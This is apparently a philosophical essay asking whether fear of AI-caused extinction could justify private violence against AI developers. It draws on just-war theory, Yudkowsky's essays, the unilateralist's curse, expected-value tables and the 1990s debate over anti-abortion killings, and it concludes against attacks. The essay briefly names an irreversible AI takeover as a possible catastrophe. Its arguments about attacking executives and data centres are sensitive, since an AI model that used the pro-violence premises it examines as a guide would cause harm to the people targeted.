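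Walzer's main answer is that the survival and freedom of political communities are the highest values of international society. Coady replies that some rebel organisations can reasonably claim to act for political communities too. He then asks why the exception should not also cover a huge corporation on which many people's livelihoods depend, or an individual in desperate trouble. The exception seems plausible because it is supposed to be extremely rare, so it becomes less plausible with each group that may use it. Coady concludes that nobody should have it. Schwenkenbecher (2023), reviewing Coady's later book on terrorism, notes that he has not changed his mind.

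In a later reprint of an essay on excuses for terrorism, Walzer conceded that a group other than a state might be justified in using terrorism if it faced genocide, though he added that no recent terrorists had been in that position. *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"* (Lund 2011) defends the original doctrine as narrow and consistent with the value Walzer places on political community. This may show that Walzer does not contradict himself, but it does not answer Coady's doubt that states deserve special treatment.

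### Primoratz's narrower exception

Primoratz agrees with Coady about the bias towards states but does not want an absolute ban. He finds Walzer's standard too loose. Walzer variously describes the danger as a threat to morality itself, the extermination or enslavement of many peoples, or of one, and a threat to the "survival and freedom" of a political community. The last could mean only that a state loses its independence, and Primoratz does not think preventing this could justify killing large numbers of civilians.

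Primoratz replaces the whole range with what he calls a moral disaster, meaning the extermination of an entire people or its expulsion from its land by ethnic cleansing. Enslavement does not count, partly because an enslaved people can still hope to be free one day. The exception protects peoples whether or not they have a state. Primoratz does not extend it to a person about to be murdered, who may not use a bystander as a shield. He treats the cases differently partly because of the number of deaths, and partly because a people connects its members to a past they remember and a future they hope for.

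Primoratz also rejects Walzer's wager. Walzer stresses how terrible the danger is, but killing innocent people is terrible too, so Primoratz requires very strong reasons to believe that terrorism will work and that nothing else will. Without such reasons, a people must refrain from terrorism even when it faces extermination. He thinks history may not contain a case that meets his conditions, and he does not think the bombing of Germany met them.

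Coady and Nathanson would object that any exception, however narrow, invites abuse. Primoratz answers that this argument weakens as the harm from obeying a ban on terrorism grows. He asks us to imagine telling a people facing extermination that they may not use terrorism, their only means of saving themselves, because others might later misuse the precedent. His reply is strong when the threat is plain to everyone, as when an army is already carrying out massacres, but weaker when people disagree about whether the threat exists, because the misuse Nathanson fears is then much more likely.

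### Where a ban gives way

Walzer and Primoratz both hold a version of threshold deontology. Deontologists think that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. Threshold deontologists think that such an act becomes permissible when the results of not doing it would be bad enough. If the threshold for killing one innocent person is a million deaths, you may kill her to save a million people but not to save 999,999.

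Any such number looks arbitrary. If the threshold is a million lives, the millionth person at risk makes it permissible to commit what would otherwise be murder, even though that person's life is worth no more than anyone else's. It is also hard to see why consequences should decide whether the killing is permissible when a million lives are at stake but not when half a million are.

A threshold deontologist can answer the second complaint by saying that results always count but rights count for much more, so only an enormous harm outweighs them. Primoratz points out that rejecting consequentialism means denying that only results matter, which is compatible with thinking that they matter a great deal. The first complaint is about precision. Nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but some men are clearly bald. Likewise, the threshold may have clear cases on either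 side and a grey area between them.

This works better as a defence of the theory than as guidance for people who have to apply it. Nathanson observes that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans would have called their situation a supreme emergency, although it fell far short of Walzer's standard. He adds that Osama bin Laden's supporters probably thought they faced one too. According to Dissent, Coady similarly complains that Walzer's idea is "too elastic" because it relies on subjective views of what an emergency is.

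The exact threshold matters least for human extinction, because the death of everyone must exceed any threshold. But an attack could at best lower the probability of extinction, and presumably only that reduction counts towards the threshold, as with proportionality in self-defence. If an attack would hardly change the probability, the ban on killing innocent people may still hold, even though the danger is so grave.

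### Whether feared extinction by AI meets the conditions

If advanced AI threatens catastrophe, gravity is the easiest condition to satisfy. Walzer wrote that the loss of a community is greater than any we can imagine "except for the destruction of humanity itself". Extinction would also be a moral disaster in Primoratz's sense, since it would exterminate every people. Other outcomes called existential threats are less clear. An AI takeover that left humans alive would resemble enslavement, which Primoratz does not count as a moral disaster, partly because it can end. A takeover that humans could never reverse might therefore qualify.

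People disagree about whether the danger from AI is close enough to count as a supreme emergency. Walzer insists that a serious but distant danger does not count, and he criticises Churchill's plan for Norway on this ground. Churchill wanted to cut off Germany's iron ore, and Britain mined neutral Norway's waters in April 1940, before the Allied armies had fought a single battle. Germany invaded Norway the next day. Walzer thinks Britain overrode Norway's rights at the first minute instead of the last. People who fear superintelligence reply, as they do about imminence in self-defence, that the last minute would be too late. It seems reasonable to judge how close a danger is by how soon the last chance to prevent it will pass. But nobody knows when that will be for AI, and even people who agree about the danger disagree about the timing.

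Sincere and well-informed people can also be wrong about an emergency. Walzer describes the scientists, many of them refugees from Europe, who urged President Roosevelt to build an atomic bomb because they feared Germany would build one first. In November 1944 they learned that the Germans had made little progress. By then they no longer controlled what their government would do with the bomb. Albert Einstein said he would "never have lifted a finger" if he had known. The scientists' fear was reasonable, and they worked through a government that could check it against intelligence reports. A private attacker has no such check and cannot undo the killings if the fear proves mistaken.

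The condition of last resort is not met. Walzer writes in *Excusing Terror* that a movement has to try everything, and try it many times, before it can claim to have no options left. He is thinking of movements that hold one demonstration, fail to win at once, and decide they may kill. Campaigners have pressed governments about extinction from AI for only a few years, and governments can still pass laws and sign treaties. A defender of violence may say there is no time for decades of patient politics. A shortage of time would give campaigners a reason to do more now, but it would not show that persuasion has already failed.

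Campaigners may go on failing because most voters don't share their fear. One of the Gifford Lectures, a series given at Scottish universities, considers people who believe that abortion is murder and cannot persuade the electorate to ban it. They may come to see firebombing a clinic as a justified last resort. The reasoning is the same as in the AI case, but few people who find it persuasive about AI would accept it about abortion. They could reply that they are right about AI and the clinic bomber is wrong about abortion, but the clinic bomber would say the reverse. People who lose an argument in a democracy are free to keep arguing, so they have not run out of options. Fotion would add that attackers always have an alternative to killing innocent people, because they could attack those responsible instead. This does not justify attacking executives, but it makes terrorism in the narrow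 sense even harder to present as a last resort.

Walzer and Primoratz disagree about how likely an attack must be to succeed before anyone may make the wager. Primoratz demands strong evidence, and nobody has strong evidence that killing innocent people would stop the development of AI. Walzer asks for less, but he still says that the person making the wager must have studied the case closely, taken the best advice available and looked for alternatives. Even a government that did much of this could be mistaken. According to Walzer, many experts now think the war might have ended sooner if Britain had concentrated its bombers on targets such as oil refineries. An attack over AI would have to influence every company and government able to build the technology, which is harder than weakening one enemy.

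The last condition concerns who may invoke the exception. Walzer says that individuals in danger "can only attack their attackers", so he would not allow a private person to kill innocent people even to survive. Primoratz extends the exception to an organisation that fights on behalf of a people without a state. Walzer complains that terrorists have usually been unable to win their own people's organised support and have not tried to obtain their authority. Humanity has no state either, but someone who attacks innocent people over AI has no such authority from humanity.

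Jeremy Waldron asks in *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"* whether our enemies could use the exception too. They could if sincere belief in a coming catastrophe is enough to invoke it. Someone convinced that a hostile government will enslave the world unless its rivals build superintelligence first could claim a supreme emergency and attack people who campaign to slow AI down. A private person who claims the exception for fear of AI has to explain why this other person may not claim it too. They can't just answer that their own fear is correct, because the other person believes the same about theirs.

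## Whether believing in an existential threat changes the calculation

People who warn that AI could kill everyone often hear that they can't mean it, because anyone who really expected extinction would have turned to violence by now. Some people say this to urge violence, and others say it to discredit the belief by arguing that those who hold it must be lying or confused. Both arguments depend on the assumption that the belief would make violence the sensible thing to do.

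Both versions circulated in 2026. According to Yudkowsky, some accelerationists (people who want AI development to go faster) taunted campaigners for their restraint both before and after the April attack on an AI executive's home, although other accelerationists objected. The discrediting version became common in September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Some readers decided this was publicity. Others, according to Goedecke's *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, thought that people who believed this would be bombing data centres instead of posting on Twitter.

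Goedecke is unsure about the danger but thinks the researchers are sincere, because some of them have been writing about it since the 2000s, when it sounded like science fiction. He says they might keep working on AI because many of them think a superintelligence with the right goals is humanity's best hope of long-term survival. That gives them another reason to want a careful group to build it first. This reasoning may be mistaken, but a person can act on it and still fear AI.

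Other critics accept that the belief is sincere and blame it for the violence. After the April attack, some supporters of the technology industry said that "doomers" should look at what they had "helped incite", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Dossier wrote that the movement had "spawned a new wave of political violence". A critic who combines this complaint with the charge of insincerity leaves believers no way to answer, because the critic dismisses peaceful believers as frauds and treats any who turn violent as evidence that the belief is dangerous.

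### Why certainty about the danger is not enough

Yudkowsky answered the taunt in April 2026 by asking how sure you would have to be that your child had terminal cancer before you started killing puppies. It doesn't matter whether you are 10 per cent sure or 99.9 per cent sure, because killing puppies does not cure cancer. He argued that being desperate does not make an act more effective, although people tend to assume that a sufficiently terrible act must accomplish something and that only morality stops desperate people from committing it.

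The comparison is a little unfair, because puppies have nothing to do with cancer, whereas an AI company does contribute to the danger the attacker fears. An attack might also frighten some researchers into giving up. A closer comparison would be a parent who attacks the owner of a factory whose fumes made their child ill. The owner may deserve blame, but the attack would not cure the child. Still, Yudkowsky's reply depends on the factual claim that attacks on AI developers would not reduce the danger, mainly because other companies and researchers would carry on the work.

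An invented example shows how much depends on that claim. Suppose an attack has a 5 per cent chance of reducing the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points and a 50 per cent chance of increasing it by 0.05 points, perhaps by discrediting the people campaigning for a treaty. Otherwise it has no effect on the risk.

| Effect of the attack | Probability | Change in risk (percentage points) | Probability × change |
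|---|---|---|---|
| Reduces the risk | 5% | −0.10 | −0.005 |
| Backfires | 50% | +0.05 | +0.025 |
| Changes nothing | 45% | 0 | 0 |
| Expected change | | | +0.020 |

Success would lower the risk by twice as much as a backfire would raise it, but a backfire is ten times as likely, so the attack raises the risk by 0.02 percentage points on average. With eight billion people alive, that is 1.6 million expected deaths, not counting anyone the attack itself injures. If extinction would also prevent a trillion future people from living, the expected loss grows by another 200 million lives. Higher stakes make the expected loss larger but can't turn it into a gain, so the more someone thinks is at stake, the stronger their reason not to attack. To break even, the attack would need a 25 per cent chance of success instead of 5, or only a 10 per cent chance of backfiring instead of 50.

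The table does not include how likely extinction was to begin with. Even if humanity has only a 1 per cent chance of surviving, an attack that backfires and lowers that chance by 0.05 percentage points destroys a twentieth of it. So a desperate person would be wrong to dismiss the table on the grounds that someone who is almost certainly doomed has nothing to lose.

A defender of violence can choose different numbers. If the attack would reduce the risk by 0.02 percentage points on average, it would save 1.6 million expected lives, and a pure consequentialist would have to call it right, even if it killed innocent people, unless some other available act would do better. Even reducing the risk of extinction by one in a billion would save eight expected lives, which on this view outweighs killing seven people.

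An attack still has to achieve more than everything else the attacker might have done, because someone who goes to prison can no longer campaign, give money or do research. For anyone who isn't a pure consequentialist, the rights of innocent victims and the lack of consent from the people being defended would still count against the attack, as would the danger of a rule that let others do the same.

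When people on Twitter asked Yudkowsky whether terrorism would therefore be worth it if it worked, he denied having said so. He referred them to something he wrote in 2008 about why people should not trust their own reasoning in such calculations.

### Why an attacker's own estimate is unreliable

Yudkowsky's *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008) suggests that people may have evolved to believe sincerely that they are acting for the good of others when their behaviour serves themselves. On this view, a revolutionary who thinks the present rulers are corrupt takes power and becomes corrupt too, without planning to, because ancestors who behaved like this left more descendants. Yudkowsky describes such people as running on corrupted hardware. He concludes that even someone who cares only about results may have good reason to obey a flat ban on certain acts instead of working out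 the results each time.

Someone who attacks an AI company will probably go to prison, but they may still want to feel important, to be admired by a few people online, or to act on anger. Any of these motives could make the case for an attack look stronger to them than it is.

Even a person with good judgement would often be wrong, because acts of this kind rarely help. Suppose that one in every thousand killings that people consider for the greater good would serve it, and that someone judges each case correctly 95 per cent of the time. Out of a thousand cases, this person will probably approve the one that would help, but will also approve about 50 that would not. When this person concludes that a killing would be for the best, they have about a 2 per cent chance of being right.

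Philosophers' examples usually remove this problem by assuming that we know pushing one man in front of the trolley will save five others and that nothing else will. Yudkowsky replies that no human can know this, so he won't conclude that he may kill. Some of his readers asked why the limits that our unreliability requires should happen to match existing laws and customs. They probably don't match exactly, and people have sometimes been right to break the law. But a killing can't be undone, so it makes sense for people with unreliable judgment to follow the ban on it strictly. Readers also asked what happens when the stakes become very large. Larger stakes increase the benefit of a killing that really would help, but they also give a better pretext to someone who wants to kill for other reasons, and they make a mistake more harmful.

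Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that trouble arises even among unselfish people with no bias at all. Imagine that several people could each carry out some act alone, and that the act would in fact do harm. Each of them estimates its value, and the estimates contain random errors. The act will happen if even one person's estimate is too high by a large enough margin. If each of *N* people has a probability *p* of wrongly judging the act to be good, the probability that at least one of them does it is

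1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If 100 people each have a 2 per cent chance of making the mistake, the chance that all of them refrain is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13 per cent, so the chance that at least one acts is about 87 per cent. With ten people, it would be about 18 per cent.

Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, expecting that they "could do little harm". Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

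The formula assumes that people make mistakes independently. People who read the same websites and talk to one another tend to make the same mistakes, so the chance that at least one of a hundred people would act is lower than 87 per cent. But if they were wrong, several might act at once.

Someone who wants to attack an AI company when almost everyone else with the same fears opposes it is more likely to have made the largest error than to have noticed something thousands of others missed. The same problem occurs in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value, so sensible bidders offer less to allow for it. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, with four people able to act, each should hold back unless the estimated benefit is at least as large as the typical error in such estimates. Each person has to be more cautious when more people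 could act.

Few people could do this arithmetic about a real decision, so "The Unilateralist's Curse" also suggests a simpler rule, "comply in action, defy in thought". You can keep believing that everyone else is wrong, but you defer to the law or to a vote when deciding what to do. The paper acknowledges that this seems to condemn Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have disagreed. It replies that we may remember the lone dissenters who were right better than those who were wrong, and that the relevant vote might include outsiders, many of whom would have wanted the documents published. Counting outsiders' votes would not help an attacker, because it is hard to imagine the public voting for murder. Ellsberg also differs from an attacker in that he gave people information and left them to decide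 what to do about it.

A defender of violence can point out that AI companies also act unilaterally. If ten companies could build a superintelligence and nine think it too dangerous, the most optimistic one will build it. This is a good argument for rules that bind all of them. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its dangers together, and scientists at a conference the following year agreed on the conditions for resuming it. A person who attacks an AI company because of their own private estimate of the danger only adds another unilateral decision.

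### Tiny chances of saving everyone

An attacker might accept all this and still argue that, with stakes so vast, even a minute chance of saving humanity is worth a few lives. The argument has to rely on a minute chance because one attack is very unlikely to save humanity, whereas the fear of AI itself rests on a risk that believers put above 10 per cent.

When a huge number of future lives is at stake, a small difference between two guesses can decide whether an attack seems justified. Suppose an attack has one chance in a billion of saving a future that would contain a quadrillion people (a million billion). That would save a million expected lives, which seems to justify almost anything. But suppose the attack also has one chance in 900 million of preventing that future, say by wrecking a treaty that would have worked. That would lose about 1.1 million expected lives, more than the attack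 would save. No one could have evidence showing which of the two probabilities is larger.

Someone who always acts on such calculations can also be persuaded by anyone with a sufficiently dramatic story, including one in which delaying superintelligence means that trillions of future lives are lost. It seems wiser to treat probabilities this small as a sign that we don't know what an act would do, and to choose acts that some evidence supports.

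### Torres's criticism of astronomical stakes

The intellectual historian Émile Torres thinks this way of reasoning is dangerous in itself. Torres criticises longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is one of our most important moral priorities. If trillions of trillions of people might live one day, the suffering of people alive now can seem trivial. In Current Affairs' *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies* (2023), Torres objects to ideologies that use the promise of "astronomical future value" to rationalise bad conduct. Torres told Farsight, a magazine about the future, that "true believers" in longtermism could use it "to justify extreme measures, including violence".

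Longtermists complain that Torres quotes them selectively. In one passage that Torres cites, Bostrom wrote that reducing existential risk should be priority "number one, two, three and four", but he limited this to standard utilitarians at the start of the sentence. Longtermists also say that later versions of the view, such as Toby Ord's in *The Precipice*, do not rely on all the ethical assumptions that Torres criticises. These replies are fair as a defence of what longtermists have written, but they are weaker against Torres's prediction about true believers, because someone looking for permission to do something terrible may ignore the qualifications.

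The prediction has some support. Russell Lundberg, a professor of security studies, writes in HSToday's *Violence Against AI Has Started, and It is Following a Familiar Pattern* that someone angry about a lost job wants a particular remedy and may stop once they get it. Someone who thinks a technology will end the human species has no such stopping point and may come to see almost any act as justified. Lundberg compares this with apocalyptic religious movements and adds that it is uncommon, since few people hold the belief strongly enough to kill for it. Tech Policy Press' *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* gives the example of Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who defended nearly twenty years of bombings as a way to save humanity from industrial technology.

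However, Kaczynski was not multiplying probabilities by trillions of future people. His case suggests that expecting a disaster can help lead a person to violence, but not that longtermism is to blame. Someone who expects extinction within a decade can want to prevent it without caring about the distant future, because it would kill the eight billion people alive now, including their own family.

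High estimates of the risk also make it harder to claim that the future is astronomically valuable. Suppose humanity faces a 20 per cent risk of extinction in every century, for ever. It would survive for four more centuries on average, and removing all of this century's risk would add only one. To get an astronomical number, you have to assume that the risk is high now but will soon fall almost to zero and stay there. This may happen, but someone who kills for the sake of trillions of future people is also relying on that assumption.

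Critics want people to use less apocalyptic language, but that advice is hard to follow for someone who thinks the language is accurate. Yudkowsky argues that a movement's leaders should tell their followers not to be violent, and that they do, but that society can't forbid discussion of an important danger just because an unstable person might react badly. There is still a strong case for speaking carefully, because a warning is more dangerous if it leaves people believing nothing lawful can help than if it tells them what they can usefully do.

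### The same taunt about abortion

American opponents of abortion faced this taunt in the 1990s. Paul Hill, who killed a doctor who performed abortions and the doctor's security guard in Pensacola, Florida, argued that people may use the same force to defend an unborn child as to defend a born one. Time's *Why Not Kill the Baby Killers?* put the challenge to the wider movement. Many of its members compared abortion to the Holocaust, and during the Holocaust it would surely have been right to kill a camp guard if that would have slowed the murders. The article also allowed that someone who thinks abortion is murder might reasonably reject killing, because America is not Nazi Germany.

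Alvare, Arkes and colleagues (1994), in *Killing Abortionists*, a symposium in the religious magazine First Things, replied to Hill. Most of them agreed with him that abortion kills a child, and almost all of them denied that this justified what he had done. Their reasons correspond closely to the premises that an attack over AI would need:

- **Success.** Frederica Mathewes-Green called shooting a doctor futile, because the woman would take her money to another one. Francis Canavan thought it also harmed a cause that could succeed only by persuasion.
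- **Necessity.** Bernard Nathanson pointed out that the courts, the legislatures and the streets were still open to Hill. Ann Scheidler noted that nobody can be certain what a doctor will do on a given day, since several had walked into their clinics one morning and quit.
- **Authority.** Ronald Sider and Keith Pavlischek observed that even Calvin's defence of resistance to tyrants left it to lesser officials and not to private citizens. Hill could not claim to act for a community, because his own church had excommunicated him.
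- **Rights.** Cardinal John O'Connor held that a good end does not justify an evil means and that a person defending someone else may not intend to kill. He also asked where the violence would end, since a clinic guard could use lethal force against the attacker.

Canavan added that if a legal system let Hill act on his own judgement, it would have to let animal-rights activists, environmentalists and the enemies of environmentalists do the same.

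Hadley Arkes came closest to accepting Hill's reasoning. He thought that killing the doctor and performing an abortion could not be morally equivalent, but he would not endorse the killing, partly because the public would take an endorsement as permission for more killings. Arkes worried that he had already said too much, and with some reason, since a reader who agrees with everything except the appeal to prudence is left with an argument for violence. Robert George contributed a satire in which he was "personally opposed" to killing abortionists but would not impose his view on others. Feuerherd later set the satire beside George's condemnation of the 2009 murder of another abortion doctor, George Tiller, in *From 'Moderately Pro-Choice' to 'Gravely Wicked'*.

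Many readers were not satisfied. In First Things' *March Letters* (1995), one wrote that the contributors were in no position to condemn Hill, whom he saw as an extension of themselves. Another rejected violence on religious grounds but thought Hill's conclusion followed logically from his premise. A third wondered whether he himself was merely a coward making up philosophical excuses. If he and his family were about to be slaughtered, he said, he would call anyone who stepped in a hero, even if the rescue failed.

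David Klinghoffer used the taunt to discredit the belief that abortion is murder. In *Baby Talk* (First Things, 1995), he argued that if opponents of abortion really thought a million children were murdered every year, they would be forming secret paramilitary units. Since they were not, he said, they should stop calling abortion murder. He opposed abortion himself, on other grounds. He also complained that whenever his allies mentioned the practical drawbacks of violence, the discussion ended quickly and with relief. He had never heard anyone compare the merits of force and persuasion at length.

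That complaint applies to people who fear AI as well. If they say that violence would not work, they need evidence for it, not just relief at having found a respectable answer. But Klinghoffer is wrong to infer that people who refrain from violence don't believe what they say. His example is a theologian with a machine gun at the gate of Auschwitz, who could free some prisoners by shooting a couple of guards. The example is persuasive because the shooting would work. Nathanson's own example was the 1942 killing of Reinhard Heydrich, one of the planners of the Holocaust. A reader replied in the First Things letters that Heydrich was easily replaced and that his death did not interfere with the mass killing. A person could be fully convinced that the Holocaust was evil and still doubt that this assassination saved any Jews.

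In two respects, Hill had a better case than someone who attacks an AI company. On his beliefs, each abortion prevented saves a life, even if all the others go ahead. But as Yudkowsky points out, stopping 5 per cent of AI research would not save 5 per cent of humanity. Hill also knew which doctor would perform the abortions and when, whereas nobody knows which AI system, if any, would cause extinction. Yet most leaders of the anti-abortion movement, which shared his belief, rejected what he did.

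### Justified and excusable acts

Canavan wrote that one could understand why people with "strong emotions and unstable minds" killed abortion doctors, but that they were not justified in doing so. Philosophers make the same distinction between a justification and an excuse. A justified act is permissible, all things considered, while an excused act is wrong, but mental illness, extreme pressure or a reasonable mistake, for example, removes or reduces the person's blame.

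If an attack were justified, other people could generally help with it or do the same thing themselves, but they may not if it is only excusable. A court might consider an attacker's extreme fear or illness in sentencing without conceding that the attack was right.

A sincere attacker's most likely defense is that they made a reasonable mistake. They would have to have believed both that AI threatens everyone and that the attack would reduce the danger. Many scientists share the first belief, and a person can hold it reasonably even if it turns out to be false. The second is much harder to defend, because others with the same fear have explained at length why they think an attack would make things worse. Someone who never considers their reasons, or dismisses them as cowardice, has not made a reasonable mistake. An attacker too ill to weigh those reasons may deserve less blame, but the illness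 does not lessen the blame of anyone who calmly goaded them into the attack.

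## Whether private attacks could stop AI, and how lawful force differs

An attack reduces the danger from AI only if it makes developers work more slowly or more carefully. That depends more on how the rest of the industry responds than on the victim.

### Why the work would go on

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, the April 2026 essay that contains his reply to the taunts, Yudkowsky begins with cases that involve no violence. He argues that if Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, decided the work was too dangerous and tried to shut the company down, Google would fire and replace him. If Google's founders ended its AI research themselves, the researchers would leave for other companies. If the person about to make the next discovery died in an accident, somebody else would make a different one a few months later. And if an AI company were ruined, its rivals would buy the chips it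 no longer wanted, because Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, cannot meet demand.

The people in these cases have far more power over AI than an attacker does. If the head of a leading laboratory could not stop AI by trying, killing that person would not stop it either.

People are not perfectly replaceable. A new chief executive takes time to learn the job, and a brilliant researcher's successor may be less brilliant. But the successor may also be less careful. Several of the executives an attacker might blame have publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction, and a board replacing one of them after an attack would have no particular reason to choose someone who shared that concern. Cautious researchers might also leave the field out of fear, while people who enjoy risk stayed. Nobody knows how large these effects would be, but they are at least as plausible as the hope that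 fear would make companies give up.

Many campaigns can make progress a little at a time. Preventing one coal-fired power station from being built leaves the world slightly cooler, even if all the others go ahead. But stopping 5 per cent of superintelligence research would only delay the same outcome, and by less than 5 per cent, because, as Yudkowsky points out, adding or removing researchers who work in parallel has a limited effect on how long a project takes.

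A ban also has to hold everywhere, because a superintelligence built in Iceland could kill people in a city that had closed all its data centres. A private group cannot impose a rule on every country. Yudkowsky notes that AI researchers use a similar argument to excuse their work, saying that others would do it if they resigned. He thinks the claim is true, whether or not it is a good excuse.

Some readers felt that he had only answered people considering a single attack, and asked why those who fear extinction should not organise enough violence to frighten the whole industry. Such a campaign would need thousands of people willing to commit murder, all of whom would have to keep it secret. Anyone able to persuade that many people to kill could surely persuade many more to vote, strike or march, and a lawful campaign could work openly and improve each year.

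### What violence would do to a treaty

Yudkowsky believes that only an agreement between governments, including the United States and China, could keep superintelligence from being built. People who want this agreement fear that violence would make it impossible. Politicians would avoid campaigners whom the public associated with murder. China's government, which does not tolerate political violence by private groups, might refuse to deal with them. Companies could cite threats of violence to justify keeping out independent auditors and silencing employees who raise concerns. Executives who feared for their lives might hurry to finish building superintelligence.

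Some of these predictions may be too gloomy. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies but still cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, because the leaders of both expected to suffer terribly in a nuclear war. If American and Chinese leaders feared superintelligence as much, a murder in San Francisco would probably not stop them from negotiating. But neither government acts that afraid yet. For now, a treaty depends on the people trying to convince them of the danger, and an attack would discredit those people.

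### Whether delay alone would be worth it

The best reply is that attacks might delay AI even if they can't stop it. If governments need a few more years to agree on a treaty, or engineers need them to learn how to control a superintelligence, a delay of some months might decide whether humanity survives. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay argues that closing Google's AI laboratory could gain months if Google were winning. The reader was defending lawful local efforts, but a would-be attacker could use the same argument.

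A delay has some value even if the catastrophe still happens afterward. If eight billion people each live two months longer, they gain about 1.3 billion years of life in total, which is a lot to weigh against one executive's life. Someone who thinks AI will cure diseases would count the two-month delay as a loss, but someone who expects extinction need not.

However, delaying one company delays AI only until a rival catches up. If the leading company loses six months and its closest rival is two months behind, AI is delayed by two months at most. The delay is shorter if the leader's researchers go to work for the rival, and there is no delay if the attack makes the other companies hurry.

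An attack can also reduce the chance of a treaty by more than the extra time increases it. Suppose that governments have the same small chance of agreeing on a workable treaty in every month until someone builds a superintelligence. If *T* months are left and an attack adds *d* more, the attack makes a treaty less likely overall when it cuts the monthly chance by more than

*d* / (*T* + *d*).

| Months left without the attack | Months gained | Cut in the monthly chance that cancels the gain |
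|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 60 | 6 | 9% |
| 12 | 1 | 8% |
| 12 | 6 | 33% |

With five years left, an attack that gained a month would do more harm than good if it made a treaty even 2 per cent less likely in each remaining month. That threshold is higher for an attacker who expects superintelligence within a year. But the last row assumes that one attack could hold back every company in the world for six months, which is hard to believe if the companies compete and can replace the people they lose. The calculation also assumes that the attack permanently reduces the chance of a treaty. If governments forgot about the attack after a few weeks, a shorter delay would make up for the damage.

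Using the time for technical research instead of a treaty creates a different problem, because many of the people who study how to control AI work for the companies that an attacker would want to frighten.

Lawful campaigns can cause delays too. If a month's delay is valuable, that is a reason to challenge a data centre's planning permission. Such a challenge can take a month or more, and it doesn't make people afraid to meet the campaigners afterwards. Another reader, replying to the one who wrote about Google, distinguished local efforts that help to build a coalition for a worldwide agreement from those that make one harder to build, and put political violence in the second group.

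### Force that people can predict and avoid

Yudkowsky does not object to all force. As a child he read that government is violence and at first took this as a libertarian lesson. He still thinks that law rests on force and that people who ask for a law should admit it. But he now sees an important difference between a tax collector and a bandit. In a state that works well, people know that nobody will shoot them if they pay their taxes. Force comes from a short list of sources, such as the country and the city, and a person of ordinary intelligence can learn their rules. He calls such force "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided".

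Such force can still be unjust, and a bullet does the same damage whether or not the person who fired it wore a uniform. But Yudkowsky claims that people's lives go better when they can work out what will get them hurt and avoid doing it. A peasant who must hand over two thirds of the harvest for very little in return is badly treated, but knows how to avoid being attacked.

He applies this to Sam Altman of OpenAI. The law Yudkowsky wants would forbid Altman, like everyone else, to build a superintelligence, and Altman would have nothing to fear if he obeyed. A private attacker cannot offer him the same safety, because if he resigned, one attacker might be satisfied while another might want him to denounce the company or might blame him for what it had already built.

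The difference also affects whether force works. A company that stops for fear of attack loses customers to companies that carry on, so it has a strong reason to hire guards and keep going. If a law stops all of them at once, no company gains by continuing, and executives who are privately worried about AI can obey the law without ruining their firms. The threat of legal force may then be enough to stop them without anyone having to use it.

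Predictability cannot be all that makes force legitimate, though. A gangster who collects protection money on the first of every month is predictable, and shopkeepers can avoid a beating by paying. A group that promised to attack only companies training AI systems above a certain size would also have announced a rule that people could know and obey. But neither the gangster nor the group has the authority to make rules for other people. One of Yudkowsky's readers accepts that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism, but complains that the essay never shows why only states may punish.

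### What the TIME article proposed

Critics often cite Yudkowsky's March 2023 TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, as evidence that he favours violence. He was responding to an open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, which he thought was far too little. The article proposed an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or their armed forces. Countries would shut down the largest clusters of AI chips, track every AI chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use to train a system, lowering the cap as training methods improved.

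The disputed passage concerns countries that stay outside the agreement. Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence showed one of them was building a large cluster, governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the ban, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that allied nuclear powers should be prepared to run some risk of a nuclear exchange. In later notes he explained that he meant the risk that the other country would retaliate with nuclear weapons, and that he did not want anyone to use them first.

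Some accelerationists shortened this to a call for "bombing datacenters", a phrase he says he never used. It omits who would do the bombing and under what conditions, so a reader might imagine a private attack instead of an air force enforcing a treaty. Others claimed that he had proposed "nuking" data centres, which he did not do in the article. He has since written that even if North Korea built an unmonitored data centre, diplomacy should come first and conventional weapons would be enough. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* was more accurate. It quoted the line about airstrikes correctly, and its blunt headline had some basis, because he did ask governments in the article to rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange.

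The story about nuclear weapons comes from an interview that Yudkowsky gave earlier in 2023 to Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast. He was trying to picture a world that had survived, and asked how the United States and China might come to have a treaty to use nuclear weapons against Russia if it built too large a cluster. He later said that he had been speaking off the cuff, did not remember saying it, and had not been recommending a policy. "I recant and apologize for that phrasing and example," he wrote.

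Even when quoted correctly, the TIME proposal is extreme, and the airstrike might not be lawful. Yudkowsky concedes that treaties usually bind only the countries that sign them. He cites Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, as a precedent. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* approves of that attack but points out that it broke international law and that no treaty authorised it. This is a good objection. The allies would have announced their rule in advance, so a country that refused to sign might be able to predict and avoid a strike, but it could fairly say that it had never accepted their right to make the rule. The proposal is easier to defend if the treaty has nearly universal support, or if the strike falls on a country that signed and then cheated.

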